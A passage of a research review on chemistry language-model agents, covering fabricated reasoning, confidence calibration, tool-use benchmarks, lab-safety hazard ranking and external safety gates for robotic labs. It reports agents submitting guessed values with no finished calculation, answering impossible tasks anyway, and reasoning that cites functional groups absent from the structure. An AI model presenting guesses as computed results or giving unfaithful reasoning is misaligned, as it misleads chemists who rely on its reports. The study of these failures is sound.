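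Human reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. The commentary on another example states that the model's final structure matches the product, but as printed, the model's structure has a six-membered ring where the product has a five-membered one. A program that compared the two SMILES strings would have found the difference.

Worked examples helped the models considerably when they showed similar reactions. With three such examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5's score rose from 42.6 to 65. Similar examples roughly doubled GPT-5's score, while randomly chosen ones made almost no difference. The examples came from templates based on the test reactions, so some probably showed the same mechanism with a different side group. The gain is therefore better evidence that a model can adapt a known mechanism than that it can work out an unfamiliar one.

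### Correct answers with invented reasons

A chemist might try to detect a hallucination by reading the model's reasoning. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, tested whether that reasoning is accurate. They checked the functional groups it mentioned, small arrangements of atoms such as the acid group in salicylic acid. They counted a group as fabricated if it was absent from the question, the model's answer and the reference answer.

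In one test, a chemistry model called Chem-R wrote molecules from 3,300 descriptions. It got 41% exactly right, but its reasoning for about 31% of those correct answers included at least one fabricated group. Its reasoning for most of the wrong answers included none. A reader who judged the answers by their reasoning would therefore have rejected many correct ones and accepted many wrong ones.

The stated reasons also had little influence on the answers. When Li, Ren and colleagues replaced a true functional group in the reasoning with a false one, 5.1% of Chem-R's correct answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same change in the question. The reasoning still had some use, because Chem-R sometimes drafted pieces of SMILES in it, and corrupting those drafts harmed the answers more than changing the names of groups did.

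Rewarding truthful reasoning during training can reduce fabrication. The general model behind Chem-R fabricated 34.7% of its claims about structure. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced this to 22.1%, and further training that did not check the reasoning left it at 22.6%. Li, Ren and colleagues then continued the training but gave credit for accurate answers only when the reasoning contained no fabricated functional groups. The rate fell to 4.3%, with no loss of accuracy. The method works for functional groups because software can check them against the structure. It would be much harder to apply to claims about reaction speed.

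### Does the model's confidence help?

If models were less confident when they hallucinated, a laboratory could send the doubtful answers to a chemist. This works well only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Direct evidence from chemistry is limited. One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and measure how much the meanings of its answers vary. Li, Ren and colleagues did this for five models on twelve chemistry tasks. The average uncertainty hardly differed between models, even though some hallucinated several times as much as others, so the measure is a poor way to choose between models. A laboratory would also need to know whether a given model's less consistent answers are more likely to be wrong, which these averages don't show. Even if they are, a model that repeats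 the same false structure every time will get a low uncertainty score.

Researchers have studied stated confidence more thoroughly in other subjects. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, but on one set of questions, models became more overconfident as the questions got harder. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. The results may differ because the studies used different questions and methods. Neither study suggests that a laboratory can assume a model's stated confidence is accurate.

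A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 at 50% confidence. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their true odds of being right.

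The overconfidence study found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but up to 60% when it was attributed to the model. A laboratory might therefore get a more sceptical review of a planner's claim by presenting it in a new conversation as someone else's, though this hasn't yet been shown for chemistry.

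A laboratory could also compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on the laboratory's own questions. If the model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the laboratory can read a stated 90% as about 70% for similar questions. This correction may not hold for harder questions, where overconfidence can be greater.

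## Do chemistry tools stop a model from inventing results?

A laboratory can't rely on a model's reasoning or stated confidence to expose an invented fact, but it can give the model tools that look up or compute facts so that the model doesn't have to recall them. A database returns the recorded structure for a compound's name, a calculator works out a mass, and a route planner searches known reaction types for a way to make a compound from commercially available materials.

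The model still chooses the tool, sets its inputs, reads its output and decides whether to rely on it. Suppose the planner for the blue-dye dilution looks up the wavelength for methylene blue instead of the dye in the experiment. The database will correctly return about 665 nanometres for methylene blue, but the plan will then use that value for a different dye.

### Scores with and without tools

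The broadest comparison is Crucible Bench, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Crucible*. Its 1,078 tasks come from 18 published datasets and range from designing a molecule to interpreting measurements. Agents can call 75 specialised tools, including programs for quantum chemistry, route planning and simulating a pipetting robot. Fixed rules determine the scores. Liu and colleagues ran 14 models as simple agents, three times on each task.

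With tools, GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 0.545 out of 1, compared with 0.239 without them. All the other models also did better with tools, by between 0.15 and 0.33. The 14 models scored between 0.13 and 0.24 without tools and between 0.30 and 0.55 with them, so how well a model uses chemical software seems to account for much of the difference between them.

A small part of the gain follows from how the tasks are scored. On seventy of them, an agent earns credit only for experiments or files it produces with the tools, so an agent without tools presumably scores zero on them. For GLM-5.3, these tasks account for about 0.03 of the 0.31 gain.

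Yu, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Tooling or Not Tooling?*, found that the benefit of chemistry tools depends on the task. They extended ChemCrow to 29 tools and tested the new agent on 14 kinds of specialised task, with 50 examples of each. The results on four of these tasks show how much the type of tool matters.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | How the tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
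| Formula from a SMILES string | 8% | 100% | Counts atoms |
| SMILES string from a systematic name | 0% | 64% | Searches databases or uses a neural network |
| Product of a reaction | 12% | 78% | Uses a neural network |
| Starting materials for a product | 0% | 42% | Uses a neural network |

Counting atoms is an exact computation, and the tool removed every error. The tools for reactions are trained models that make mistakes. In the last two rows, the agent scored exactly as well as the best specialised reaction models did without a language model, so its accuracy seems to come from those models. A chemist who reviewed 102 of the agent's errors on the specialised tasks attributed 99% of them to the tools, mostly to wrong output. Some of the starting materials marked wrong may be workable, because an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the one on record.

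On exam questions, tools made the results worse. GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on 70 school and college questions, and from 40.5% to 33.8% on 93 graduate-level ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost between 6 and 7 points on each set. The sets are small, but all four scores fell. The chemist attributed 92% of the errors on these questions to reasoning.

One of those errors shows that a model with a calculator can still misinterpret correct results. The agent was asked what remains after a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine. It correctly calculated that it had 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine, and that the rubidium would use up only 0.00585 moles of bromine. It then concluded that the bromine would run out first, although its own figures showed that some would be left over.

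Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question. They didn't test this directly, but adding five worked examples of tool use to the prompt raised the Claude agent's score on the school and college questions from 70.0% to 82.9%. Claude scored 78.6% with examples and no tools, so tools don't have to lower accuracy. Both models date from 2024.

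Newer commercial models can also gain a lot from a suitable tool. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested how well models answered multiple-choice questions when they could use PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and dissolved minerals. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models gained between 15 and 41.5 percentage points over the better of their two scores without it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost 17 points, mainly because it often failed to give an answer while working through the program's output.

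### Where tools help least

The overall Crucible score conceals large differences between tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 14 models, all with tools.

| Task | What earns credit | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Energy barrier of a reaction | Within 2 kilocalories per mole | 0.40–0.83 |
| Energy difference between molecules or shapes | Within 1 kilocalorie per mole | 0.19–0.81 |
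| Energy of dissolving, or acidity | Within 1 kilocalorie per mole or 1 pKa unit | 0.24–0.80 |
| Written procedure to structured protocol | Partial credit for each correct field | 0.63–0.72 |
| Instrument data | Right set of crystals, or a value within tolerance | 0.36–0.70 |
| Simulation of moving molecules | Partial credit for passing checks | 0.13–0.65 |
| Molecule design | Every constraint met | 0.26–0.63 |
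| Structure from spectra | First candidate correct | 0.23–0.59 |
| Optimising a yield | Improvement over random search | 0.20–0.46 |
| Reaction conditions | One of ten suggestions matches the record | 0.25–0.45 |
| Retrosynthesis | One of ten routes matches the patent | 0.03–0.31 |
| Predicting a yield | Within 10 percentage points | 0.14–0.26 |

Even the weakest model scored 0.63 on translating a procedure into a protocol, the task closest to a planner's ordinary work. But the agent receives the finished procedure and only has to sort its contents into fields, so it has little to invent. Partial credit also makes a score of 0.7 easier to reach here than in task families where an answer is either right or wrong.

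Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to materials that can be bought. Even with a route planner, the best model scored only 0.31 at this. The best score for predicting yields was lower, at 0.26, which a person could match by answering 83% every time.

### Sound tools with wrong inputs

A model with chemistry tools can still invent a structure if it writes the structure itself. In one Crucible task, MiMo-V2.6-Flash had to suggest conditions for attaching a protecting group to a nitrogen atom. It chose the right catalyst, DMAP (4-dimethylaminopyridine), but wrote the SMILES string for the isomer with the dimethylamino group at position 3. It then checked the string with RDKit, which accepted it because the molecule is possible. One of the model's ten suggestions named DMAP in the right solvent and would have earned full credit with the right string. The model had a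 tool that converts names to structures but didn't use it for DMAP.

In another task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to record 2,6-dimethylmorpholine, which contains oxygen, and wrote a SMILES string without any. The tool returned the formula C₇H₁₅N, which has no oxygen, but the agent continued with the wrong compound.

A malformed input can spoil later steps even when the tool reports an error. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that had to say whether a mixture of two drugs had known side effects on the liver and bile system. It typed "SMILES:" in front of the structure, and the prediction tool rejected the input. The agent sent the same text to a second tool, which also rejected it. With no prediction from either tool, it turned to a third "tool", which was the language model again, and described the mixture as having "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures", although neither drug contains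 an isothiazolone. The model replied with a general warning about such compounds. The agent took this as expert advice and answered yes, but the recorded answer was no.

*ChemOrch* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a system that writes chemistry questions and uses tools to answer them. A malformed SMILES string early on could make every later step wrong. The system reads error messages, rewrites its code and tries again. When the researchers turned this repair off, the share of tool runs that failed rose from 18% to 47%. This repair needs an error message, so it would help with the stray "SMILES:" but not with the valid string for the wrong DMAP.

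A calculation can also finish without an error message and give a wrong number because the agent set it up badly. Quantum-chemistry programs describe electrons with a set of mathematical functions chosen during setup. Negative ions hold some electrons loosely, so they need functions that extend far from the atoms. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning left these out when it calculated the energy barrier for a reaction involving a negative ion. All six calculations finished, and it reported a barrier of −14.0 kilocalories per mole. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same mistake on a similar reaction, and its answer was 10 kilocalories per mole too low. The tool had given it a list that included suitable functions, but it identified the problem only after it had used up its computing time.

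### Guesses where the tools gave no answer

Chemistry tools can't answer every question. GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalyzed reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen, run with an additive called an isoxazole. It considered whether the additive might poison the catalyst but dismissed the idea as "speculative". It predicted a yield of 80%, and the measured yield was 0.5%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a similar mistake with a different isoxazole, predicting an 88% yield for a reaction that gave 1%. It made seven tool calls, including a search of the computer for files of published yields, but none returned anything about the yield. For reactions with yields below 20%, only 1 of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the actual yield. Every model's average prediction was too high, which is consistent with a shortage of failed reactions in the training data.

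The task asked for a prediction, so a wrong answer isn't hallucinated chemistry by itself. It would become hallucinated chemistry if a planner later reported the 80% as an experimental result.

In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a suitable tool but ran out of computing time. It had to find the energy difference between two shapes of the same molecule, and planned eight calculations of increasing detail to extrapolate to an exact answer. The tool rejected four of them because they exceeded the time allowed. The agent recognised that the remaining results were "not enough", but estimated the missing energy by scaling a correction from the other shape. It submitted 4.50 kilocalories per mole, twice the reference value.

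MiMo-V2.6-Flash had no computed energies at all when it compared two isomers, because it started with the most compute-intensive calculations and ran out of time during the first. It added up rough contributions from the bonds and submitted +7.0. The reference value was −4.8, so even the sign was wrong. On a comparable task, GLM-5.3 ran quick calculations first and timed one compute-intensive run before starting more. It finished with 27 of its 600 seconds left, and its answer was within 0.7 kilocalories of the reference.

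The scoring encourages these guesses. In the energy tasks, an agent that reports having no result gets zero, the same as one that guesses wrongly, so guessing can only raise its score. The same agents might guess less often in a laboratory that accepted "not computed" as an answer.

The molecule-design tasks provide some evidence against this hopeful view. A few of them set constraints that no molecule can satisfy, and for those an agent gets full credit for submitting nothing. Agents still submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after stating that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". The 98 attempts correspond to one attempt by each model at seven impossible tasks, although the appendix lists nine in the test set. The rate is so high that two more tasks would hardly change the conclusion that most of these agents did not decline even when they were allowed to.

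### When the agent overrules a tool

An agent may also receive a correct result and reject it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a compound from its spectra, and a tool reported that the agent's preferred structure had the wrong molecular formula, which is enough to rule it out. The agent still ranked that structure first as the "most plausible real compound" and put a candidate with the right formula second, although only the first candidate counted.

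DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did something similar with an X-ray pattern from a heated powder. During the analysis, it called one calcium phosphate "not a real phase", meaning that the data gave no good reason to think the crystal was present. It still included the compound in its answer, reasoning that the starting materials would produce it. The reference answer was calcium carbonate plus an unidentified phase.

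Huang and colleagues also found models ignoring tool output that contradicted what they had learned, though they don't say how often. They propose training models to give tool output priority over their own knowledge. This would have helped in both cases above, but a tool can be wrong too. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a web search returned silicon as the element with the lowest electron affinity in a list that included calcium, whose affinity is far lower, and the agent accepted the answer. The search service used a language model to summarise its results, so a model could still invent the answer even when the agent looked it up.

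Two successes in Crucible depended on the agent questioning a tool's answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find the energy released when a compound dissolves in water, and two methods gave −5.54 and −0.54 kilocalories per mole. It made its own estimate of −5.6 from remembered values for the compound's vapour pressure and solubility, and chose the first method's result. The reference value was −5.73. GLM-5.3 had to predict how long a compound would take to pass through a separation column, and the tool's best-fitting model gave 3.06 minutes. The agent compared the compound with a similar one, decided that this was too short, and answered 3.9. The measured time was 3.70, and 3.06 would have been outside the tolerance.

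In *MADE* (2026), a test of agents that search for new materials, the agent did better after the researchers removed a tool that ranked candidates by estimated energy. A rule that the model should always trust a tool over its own answer would therefore introduce new errors. The rule is most suitable for exact computations, such as working out a formula, and least suitable for trained predictors and summaries of web pages.

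Expectations also influence which results an agent collects. In the optimisation tasks, the agent chooses reaction conditions, receives the measured yield from a published experiment, and tries again, up to a fixed number of experiments. Its score is (*y* − *r*)/(*m* − *r*), where *y* is the best yield it found, *m* is the best possible and *r* is what random search would find on average. Scores below zero count as zero. GLM-5.3-Flash ruled out one base after a single comparison, although the four best conditions all used that base, and used its 13 remaining experiments on another. The best yield it found was 49%, while random search would have averaged 53% and the best possible was 69%, so it scored zero.

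In another set of these tasks, the three models with the highest overall scores tended to start with well-known specialised ligands (ligands are molecules that tune a metal catalyst). They rarely tried triphenylphosphine, a simple ligand that gave the highest average yield in most of the tasks. The model that ranked twelfth overall did best at optimisation. The environment supplied every yield, so none of these agents could invent one, but some still wasted experiments on what they expected to work.

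### How much to read into the scores

Some low scores reflect strict marking rather than bad chemistry. A retrosynthesis answer counts only if one of its ten routes is identical to the one in the patent. For one target, GLM-5.3-Flash proposed three routes that differed only in a single reagent, and only the third matched. Without that route, it would have scored zero for almost the same chemistry. Both DeepSeek models lost more credit to valid routes that differed from the patent than to unusable routes. The 0.31 therefore probably understates how often an agent proposes a reasonable route, although nobody tested the alternative routes.

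Some of the reference answers are also questionable. One patent procedure involved stirring a mixture, filtering it, washing the solid and drying it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash listed all four operations but lost marks because the reference answer included only filtering and washing.

Crucible also involves no new laboratory work. The optimisation tasks replay real measurements, and agents can test liquid-handling protocols only in a simulator, so spills, worn pipettes and impure reagents don't arise. Liu and colleagues tested none of the flagship closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which might score considerably higher. The gains in PHREEQC-MCQ-200 show that such models can benefit from a simulator, but not that they avoid the failures described here. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with chemistry tools.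 All the models it tested did worse as tasks required more rounds of tool calls, and GPT-5.5 often made too few calls to solve the task.

### Which inventions tools remove

Tools can remove an invented value when a program can determine the answer exactly and the result reaches the plan unchanged. Programs can determine formulas and molar masses exactly, as well as the structures of compounds that a reliable database lists by name. GLM-5.3 failed the second condition when it found ten synthesis routes that all passed the benchmark's own validity check, then retyped them instead of submitting the saved file. It closed a bracket too early, so the grader couldn't parse the answer and the score was zero. Software that passes results directly from one tool to the next would prevent this error, and would also prevent a planner from mistyping a SMILES string.

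For reactions, tools mostly move the risk of invented results from the language model to a trained predictor. This is often an improvement, since 78% is much better than 12%, but someone still has to check the prediction. For yields under untested conditions, the agents in Crucible had no tool that could supply the answer, and their tool calls made their guesses look better researched than they were.

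A laboratory could catch some of the remaining invented results by requiring each number in an agent's report to come from a named tool call or a stated calculation based on one. MiMo-V2.6-Flash's +7.0 would fail this test because no energy calculation had finished. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's report would have to show the scaled correction behind its 4.50, so a reviewer could see it. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's barrier of −14.0 would pass because it comes from six completed calculations, and only someone who knew that negative ions need different functions would see the problem.

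## Does the planner give the right dangers priority?

A planner can trace every number in a protocol to a reliable source and still give safety advice that gets someone hurt. Most laboratory work involves several dangers at once, and the planner has to decide which ones to warn about, in what order, and what to do about each. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou et al., 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4o assessed the heating of solvents in open vessels. It stressed the risk of fire but left out burns and exposure to the vapour. Such advice can be accurate, since fire is a real danger here, but still leave the chemist unprotected against the other two dangers.

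GPT-4o's answer shows misaligned safety priorities, meaning that it focuses on one danger and neglects others that are as likely or as serious. Applying this definition requires comparing dangers, which risk assessments usually do by combining the likelihood of an accident with the harm it would cause. With the solvents, a fire is fairly unlikely but could kill someone. Vapour is almost certain to escape from an open vessel, though the harm depends on the solvent and the ventilation. A chemist could therefore defend putting fire first, but leaving out the other two dangers is much harder to defend, because heat-resistant gloves and a fume hood (a ventilated cabinet with a sliding front) would easily reduce both.

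GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake on a question about a hot surface, where Zhou and colleagues fault it for putting burns ahead of fire. An instruction to give fire less priority would improve its answer about the solvents but worsen its answer about the hot surface. If these two cases are typical, the model misjudges which danger matters in the particular situation, and a developer couldn't fix that by correcting a bias toward one danger.

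### Other reasons for a missing warning

A planner may leave out a danger because it lacks the relevant information or because it doesn't use the information it has. If a plan fails to mention a solvent's harmful vapour, asking the planner directly whether the vapour is harmful can help identify the cause. If it answers yes and explains why, it had the information and didn't use it. If it answers no, it needs better information, such as a safety data sheet.

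In one of the benchmark's examples, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gases, with the front of the fume hood open 18 inches and cardboard boxes stacked nearby. A model asked for the most common hazard named a chemical spill and an obstructed evacuation, while the reference answer was exposure to toxic gas and an obstructed evacuation. Ignorance can't explain the model's choice, because the description said that the gases were toxic. The reference answer is also open to some dispute, because 18 inches is a common upper limit for working at a fume hood, and a hood in good order might contain the gas.

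A planner can also rank the dangers correctly and then accept too much risk to finish the experiment. It might rank vapour as the main danger and still leave the vessel open because setting up a condenser would take longer. Such a planner needs firmer limits on what it may do, since a better list of dangers would not change its decision. GPT-4o made a different mistake when it lowered the microscope tip, as nothing in the task called for the movement.

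Refusing harmful requests is a separate matter because it depends on what the user wants to do. A model that refuses every request for a poison may still fail to warn a student about vapour in an ordinary exercise. Refusal can also be the right response to an honest request, such as when a scientist tells a robot to heat a cracked flask. The planner should then give the crack as the reason, since the scientist will probably want to replace the flask and continue.

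### Multiple-choice questions and open ones

LabSafety Bench is the most detailed test of this kind of advice so far. Its peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of which include an image, and 404 laboratory scenarios. Each scenario has four questions about hazards, for a total of 1,616. Another 1,512 questions are about what would happen if someone took an unsafe action. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models.

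The best model answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly (547 of 632), compared with a human baseline of 65.52%. On the open questions about hazards, no model reached 70%. A multiple-choice question includes the danger among its options, so the model only has to recognise it. The open questions are closer to a planner's real work because a scientist who asks for a protocol supplies no such options.

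The models averaged 70.31% on questions about the most common hazards of a scenario and 52.91% on questions about improper operation, meaning mistakes people make or could make during the work. One plausible reason is that almost every safety text warns about fire and toxic fumes, while handling mistakes depend on the details of the procedure. Handling mistakes are also harder to describe in exactly the terms a grader expects, so part of the 17-point gap may come from the grading.

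Zhou and colleagues examined wrong answers in a case study and concluded that misaligned priorities were the most common cause. They don't give a count for each cause, so this is an expert judgement about a set of examples rather than a measured rate. The two GPT-4o cases show how much that judgement depends on how the reviewer ranks the dangers. If a second group of safety officers classified the same errors without seeing the first group's labels, the results would show how far experts agree about which danger should have come first.

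### Longer lists and higher scores

The score for a hazard question depends on how many of the reference answers the model's list covers. Listing extra dangers doesn't lower the score, and the order of the list doesn't affect it, so a model can raise its score by writing more.

Suppose a scenario has 12 plausible dangers, four of which are in the reference answer. A model that can name all 12 but cannot rank them by importance picks some at random. On average, a list of three will cover 25% of the dangers in the reference answer, a list of five will cover 42%, and a list of ten will cover 83%. The list of ten would score higher than every model in the benchmark, even though the model did not choose the dangers by importance. A scientist reading it would have to find the important warnings among at least six others.

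Zhou and colleagues checked for this effect by fixing the list at 3, 5 or 10 hazards. The ranking of the models changed, so their order in the main results is a poor guide to which one gives the best advice. The three-hazard version is the most relevant to misaligned priorities because it leaves room for only the hazards a model ranks highest. Comparing the lists would also help to separate the causes of error. If vapour exposure appears in a model's list of ten but not in its list of three, the model can identify the danger but ranks it too low. If it appears in neither, the model may be unable to identify it.

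A language model, o3-mini, graded the answers, so it had to decide whether, for example, "inhalation of fumes" covers "exposure to toxic gas". A lenient grader would raise every score, while a strict one would favour models that happen to use the reference wording. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, which could favour GPT-4o and models trained on similar material. Careful expert review may not remove this bias, because reviewers are more likely to correct a wrong item than to notice a missing one.

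The benchmark also covers older models, dating from 2023 to early 2025. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that the journal received the benchmark manuscript in May 2025 and accepted it that November. The commentary treats the benchmark as the lasting contribution and the ranking of the models as much less important, which seems right. Those 19 models scored below 70%, but models released since could score higher.

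### Hints, tools, retrieval and training

To improve the answers, Zhou and colleagues compared prompting strategies and tested the effect of hints. Hints are more useful for diagnosing a model's failure than for fixing it. If a model mentions vapour only after a hint to consider what the chemist will breathe, it had information about the vapour but gave it too little weight. But a scientist who could write that hint would not need the planner's warning.

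A safety tool like ChemCrow's can look up whether a solvent is flammable or toxic, which helps a model that lacks the facts. The model must still decide which fact matters most for an open vessel in a particular room, and a full record of the solvent's properties may give it more dangers to choose from.

The most surprising result was that most of the models tested became less accurate with retrieval-augmented generation, which adds passages found by search to the model's input before it answers. The passages came from authoritative safety material published by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the World Health Organization. The decline affected both strong commercial models and openly available ones.

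Zhou and colleagues suggest that correct passages can draw the model's attention away from small but important details in the scenario, which they call contextual distraction. The drop in accuracy doesn't establish this hypothesis. The extra text might have lowered accuracy simply by making the input longer, or the search might have returned passages about the wrong procedure. Yu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why tools lowered exam scores, and it is also untested.

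An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same scenario with no added text, with relevant safety passages, and with unrelated passages of the same length. If both kinds of passage lower accuracy equally, length is the likely cause. If relevant passages lower it more, their content must be distracting the model from the scenario. This could easily happen with the heated solvents, because a search for "heating flammable solvent" will mostly return advice about fire, which would reinforce the focus of a model that already gives fire too much attention.

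*Contextual Distraction* recommends that the model answer first, then retrieve rules and reconcile its answer with them. For the solvents, GPT-4o would write its warning about fire and then search on each remaining feature of the work, such as the open vessel, for dangers it had missed. The commentary doesn't test this method. A planner that sticks to its first answer would gain little from it, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next showed that weakness when it kept its preferred structure after a tool had ruled it out.

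Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) gave a clearer benefit than retrieval, improving a small model by 5 to 10%. This is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to run its own model, but a large model might not gain as much. Fine-tuning can also teach a model what kind of answer a test expects, so a laboratory should check that the improvement holds on scenarios from another source, such as its own accident reports, and on short lists as well as long ones.

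### Dangers seen through a robot's cameras

A planner that controls a robot has to find the dangers in the room before it can rank them. Sun, Chi and colleagues tested this in *LABSHIELD* (March 2026) with 33 models that accept images. They photographed real laboratory scenes at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models received these images with one of 164 tasks, which ranged from a single grasp to work that required moving between parts of the laboratory.

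Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks into four levels of risk. The robot may carry out a harmless task by itself. It must check or correct something before a low-risk task, stop and alert a person for a moderate-risk task, and refuse a high-risk task. The test has 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second, open-ended part, the model has to identify what is unsafe, say what kinds of accident could follow, explain its reasoning and write a plan. The safety score is the average of ten measures from the open-ended part.

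The table gives results for people and for five of the models.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Hazards named that were in the reference | Reference hazards named | Serious risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3 | 87.8% | 89.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 26.4% | 60.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 36.4% | 52.2% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2 | 38.0% | 47.0% | 26.5% |
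| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 27.8% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 27.5% | 28.5% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the best safety score in the main results, and the hazard figures help explain why. It named 60.8% of the reference hazards, more than twice as many as GPT-4o. But only about a quarter of the hazards it named were in the reference, almost the same share as for GPT-4o. These shares imply that GPT-5.2 named roughly 2.3 hazards for each reference hazard, and GPT-4o about one. GPT-5.2 found more of the real dangers largely by listing more, and it was no better at leaving out those that didn't matter. People also named about one hazard for each reference hazard, but nearly nine in ten of those they named were in the reference.

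This is better evidence about priorities than the coverage score in LabSafety Bench, because naming extra dangers lowers the result. The comparison with people is less certain, because the human annotators who wrote the reference answers and the trained annotators who provided the human baseline may share conventions about which hazards to record. A model loses credit if it names a real danger outside those conventions. This could explain part of the 50-percentage-point gap, but probably not most of it.

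The underestimation figures are more worrying for a laboratory. GPT-5.2 rated about a third of the moderate and high risks too low, while people underrated about one in twenty. A robot that made this mistake might continue a task when it should have stopped. The percentages seem to come from about 70 tasks, so the small difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o could easily be chance, and neither result shows that newer models have improved at this. A low underestimation rate also doesn't show that a planner judges risk well, because a planner that called every task dangerous would never underestimate a risk but would be useless for harmless tasks.

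Sun and colleagues conclude that models with explicit reasoning underestimate risks less often, and they name o3 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples of better risk assessment. Their figures support this for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest rate of underestimation among the models in the main results, but not for o3, which underestimated 45.7% of the serious risks, compared with 28.6% for GPT-4o. Yet o3 had the highest multiple-choice score in the table, so a laboratory that chose its model by that score would have picked one of the worse models at assessing severe danger.

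GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally accurate on the multiple-choice questions, but Claude's safety score was 9.5 points higher. Across the models, safety scores averaged 32 points lower than multiple-choice scores, while people's scores fell by less than 5 points between the same two parts. The two parts measure different things, so the size of the models' drop means little without the comparison to people.

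GPT-4o also graded the explanations and plans, and its scores were generous. It gave its own plans an average of 78.4 for being workable and safe, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. A plan can differ from the expert's and still be safe, so the match rate may be too harsh a measure. But people's plans averaged 88.4 and matched 85.4% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o missed real faults in the models' plans. GPT-5.2 also wrote some of the test's tasks, using examples supplied by experts. Its 1.1-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too small to matter anyway.

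Some of the failures occurred because the model did not detect the hazard. Sun and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced a model, and found that it concentrated on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. GPT-4o recognised only 57.1% of symbols, which could include the pictogram that marks a flammable or corrosive liquid. If a planner misses a beaker of acid, the error is in perception rather than in how it ranks dangers, and more training on the hazards of acid would not fix it. Sharper images and close views from wrist-mounted cameras did help.

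GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also had substantially worse safety results when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from their prompts. A few short rules therefore seem to improve a model's judgement in this test, whereas retrieved passages often harmed it in LabSafety Bench. The two results are compatible if a rule such as "stop and alert a person when two incompatible chemicals are close together" helps the model identify what to look for, while a long passage adds facts that it has to sort through. Nobody has compared rules and retrieved passages directly on the same scenarios.

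LABSHIELD includes newer models than LabSafety Bench, but developers have released stronger ones since March 2026. The robot in its tests supplied the photographs but didn't carry out the models' written plans, so the results can't show how often a misjudged danger would have led to an accident.

### Limits outside the model

Weak benchmark results have led some researchers to argue that safety should not depend on the model's judgement. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for controlling self-driving laboratories, cites LabSafety Bench as evidence that laboratories need limits built into the surrounding system. It says the models failed to identify hazards during "unsupervised operation". That overstates the evidence, because the models in LabSafety Bench only answered written questions. The conclusion is still reasonable, since a planner that misses a danger in a written answer is unlikely to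 catch it while controlling a robot. But the models' poor scores show only that a laboratory needs some protection, and the proposed limits must be tested separately.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that combines such limits with a memory of earlier work. The system controls a robotic arm that prepares solutions using a camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. One component keeps a record of what the equipment and vessels contain, and the planner uses that record to choose the next action. Before the arm moves, a safety gate checks that the command is in the right form, fits the current stage of the procedure, and is physically possible. For example, the gate stops the arm from picking up the pH meter while still holding a test tube. When the gate blocks a command, the planner receives the reason and tries again.

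After each experiment, another language-model component writes down lessons for later use. Some concern handling, such as when to stop tilting a tube so that the right amount comes out, and others concern strategy, such as adding about 8 grams of acid to lower the pH from 7.74 to a target of 5. The safety lessons record which commands the gate blocked and how to avoid them. The model's parameters never change, so the laboratory can use the method with a commercial model it can't retrain.

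Wang and colleagues tested it by asking for a solution with a pH of about 5. They compared four systems, each with the same three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and listed one run for each combination.

| System | Runs that reached the target | Additions of liquid per run | Commands blocked in all three runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions directly | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 11.2 minutes |
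| Reasons between actions (ReAct) | 3 of 3 | 5.7 | 5 | 25.8 minutes |
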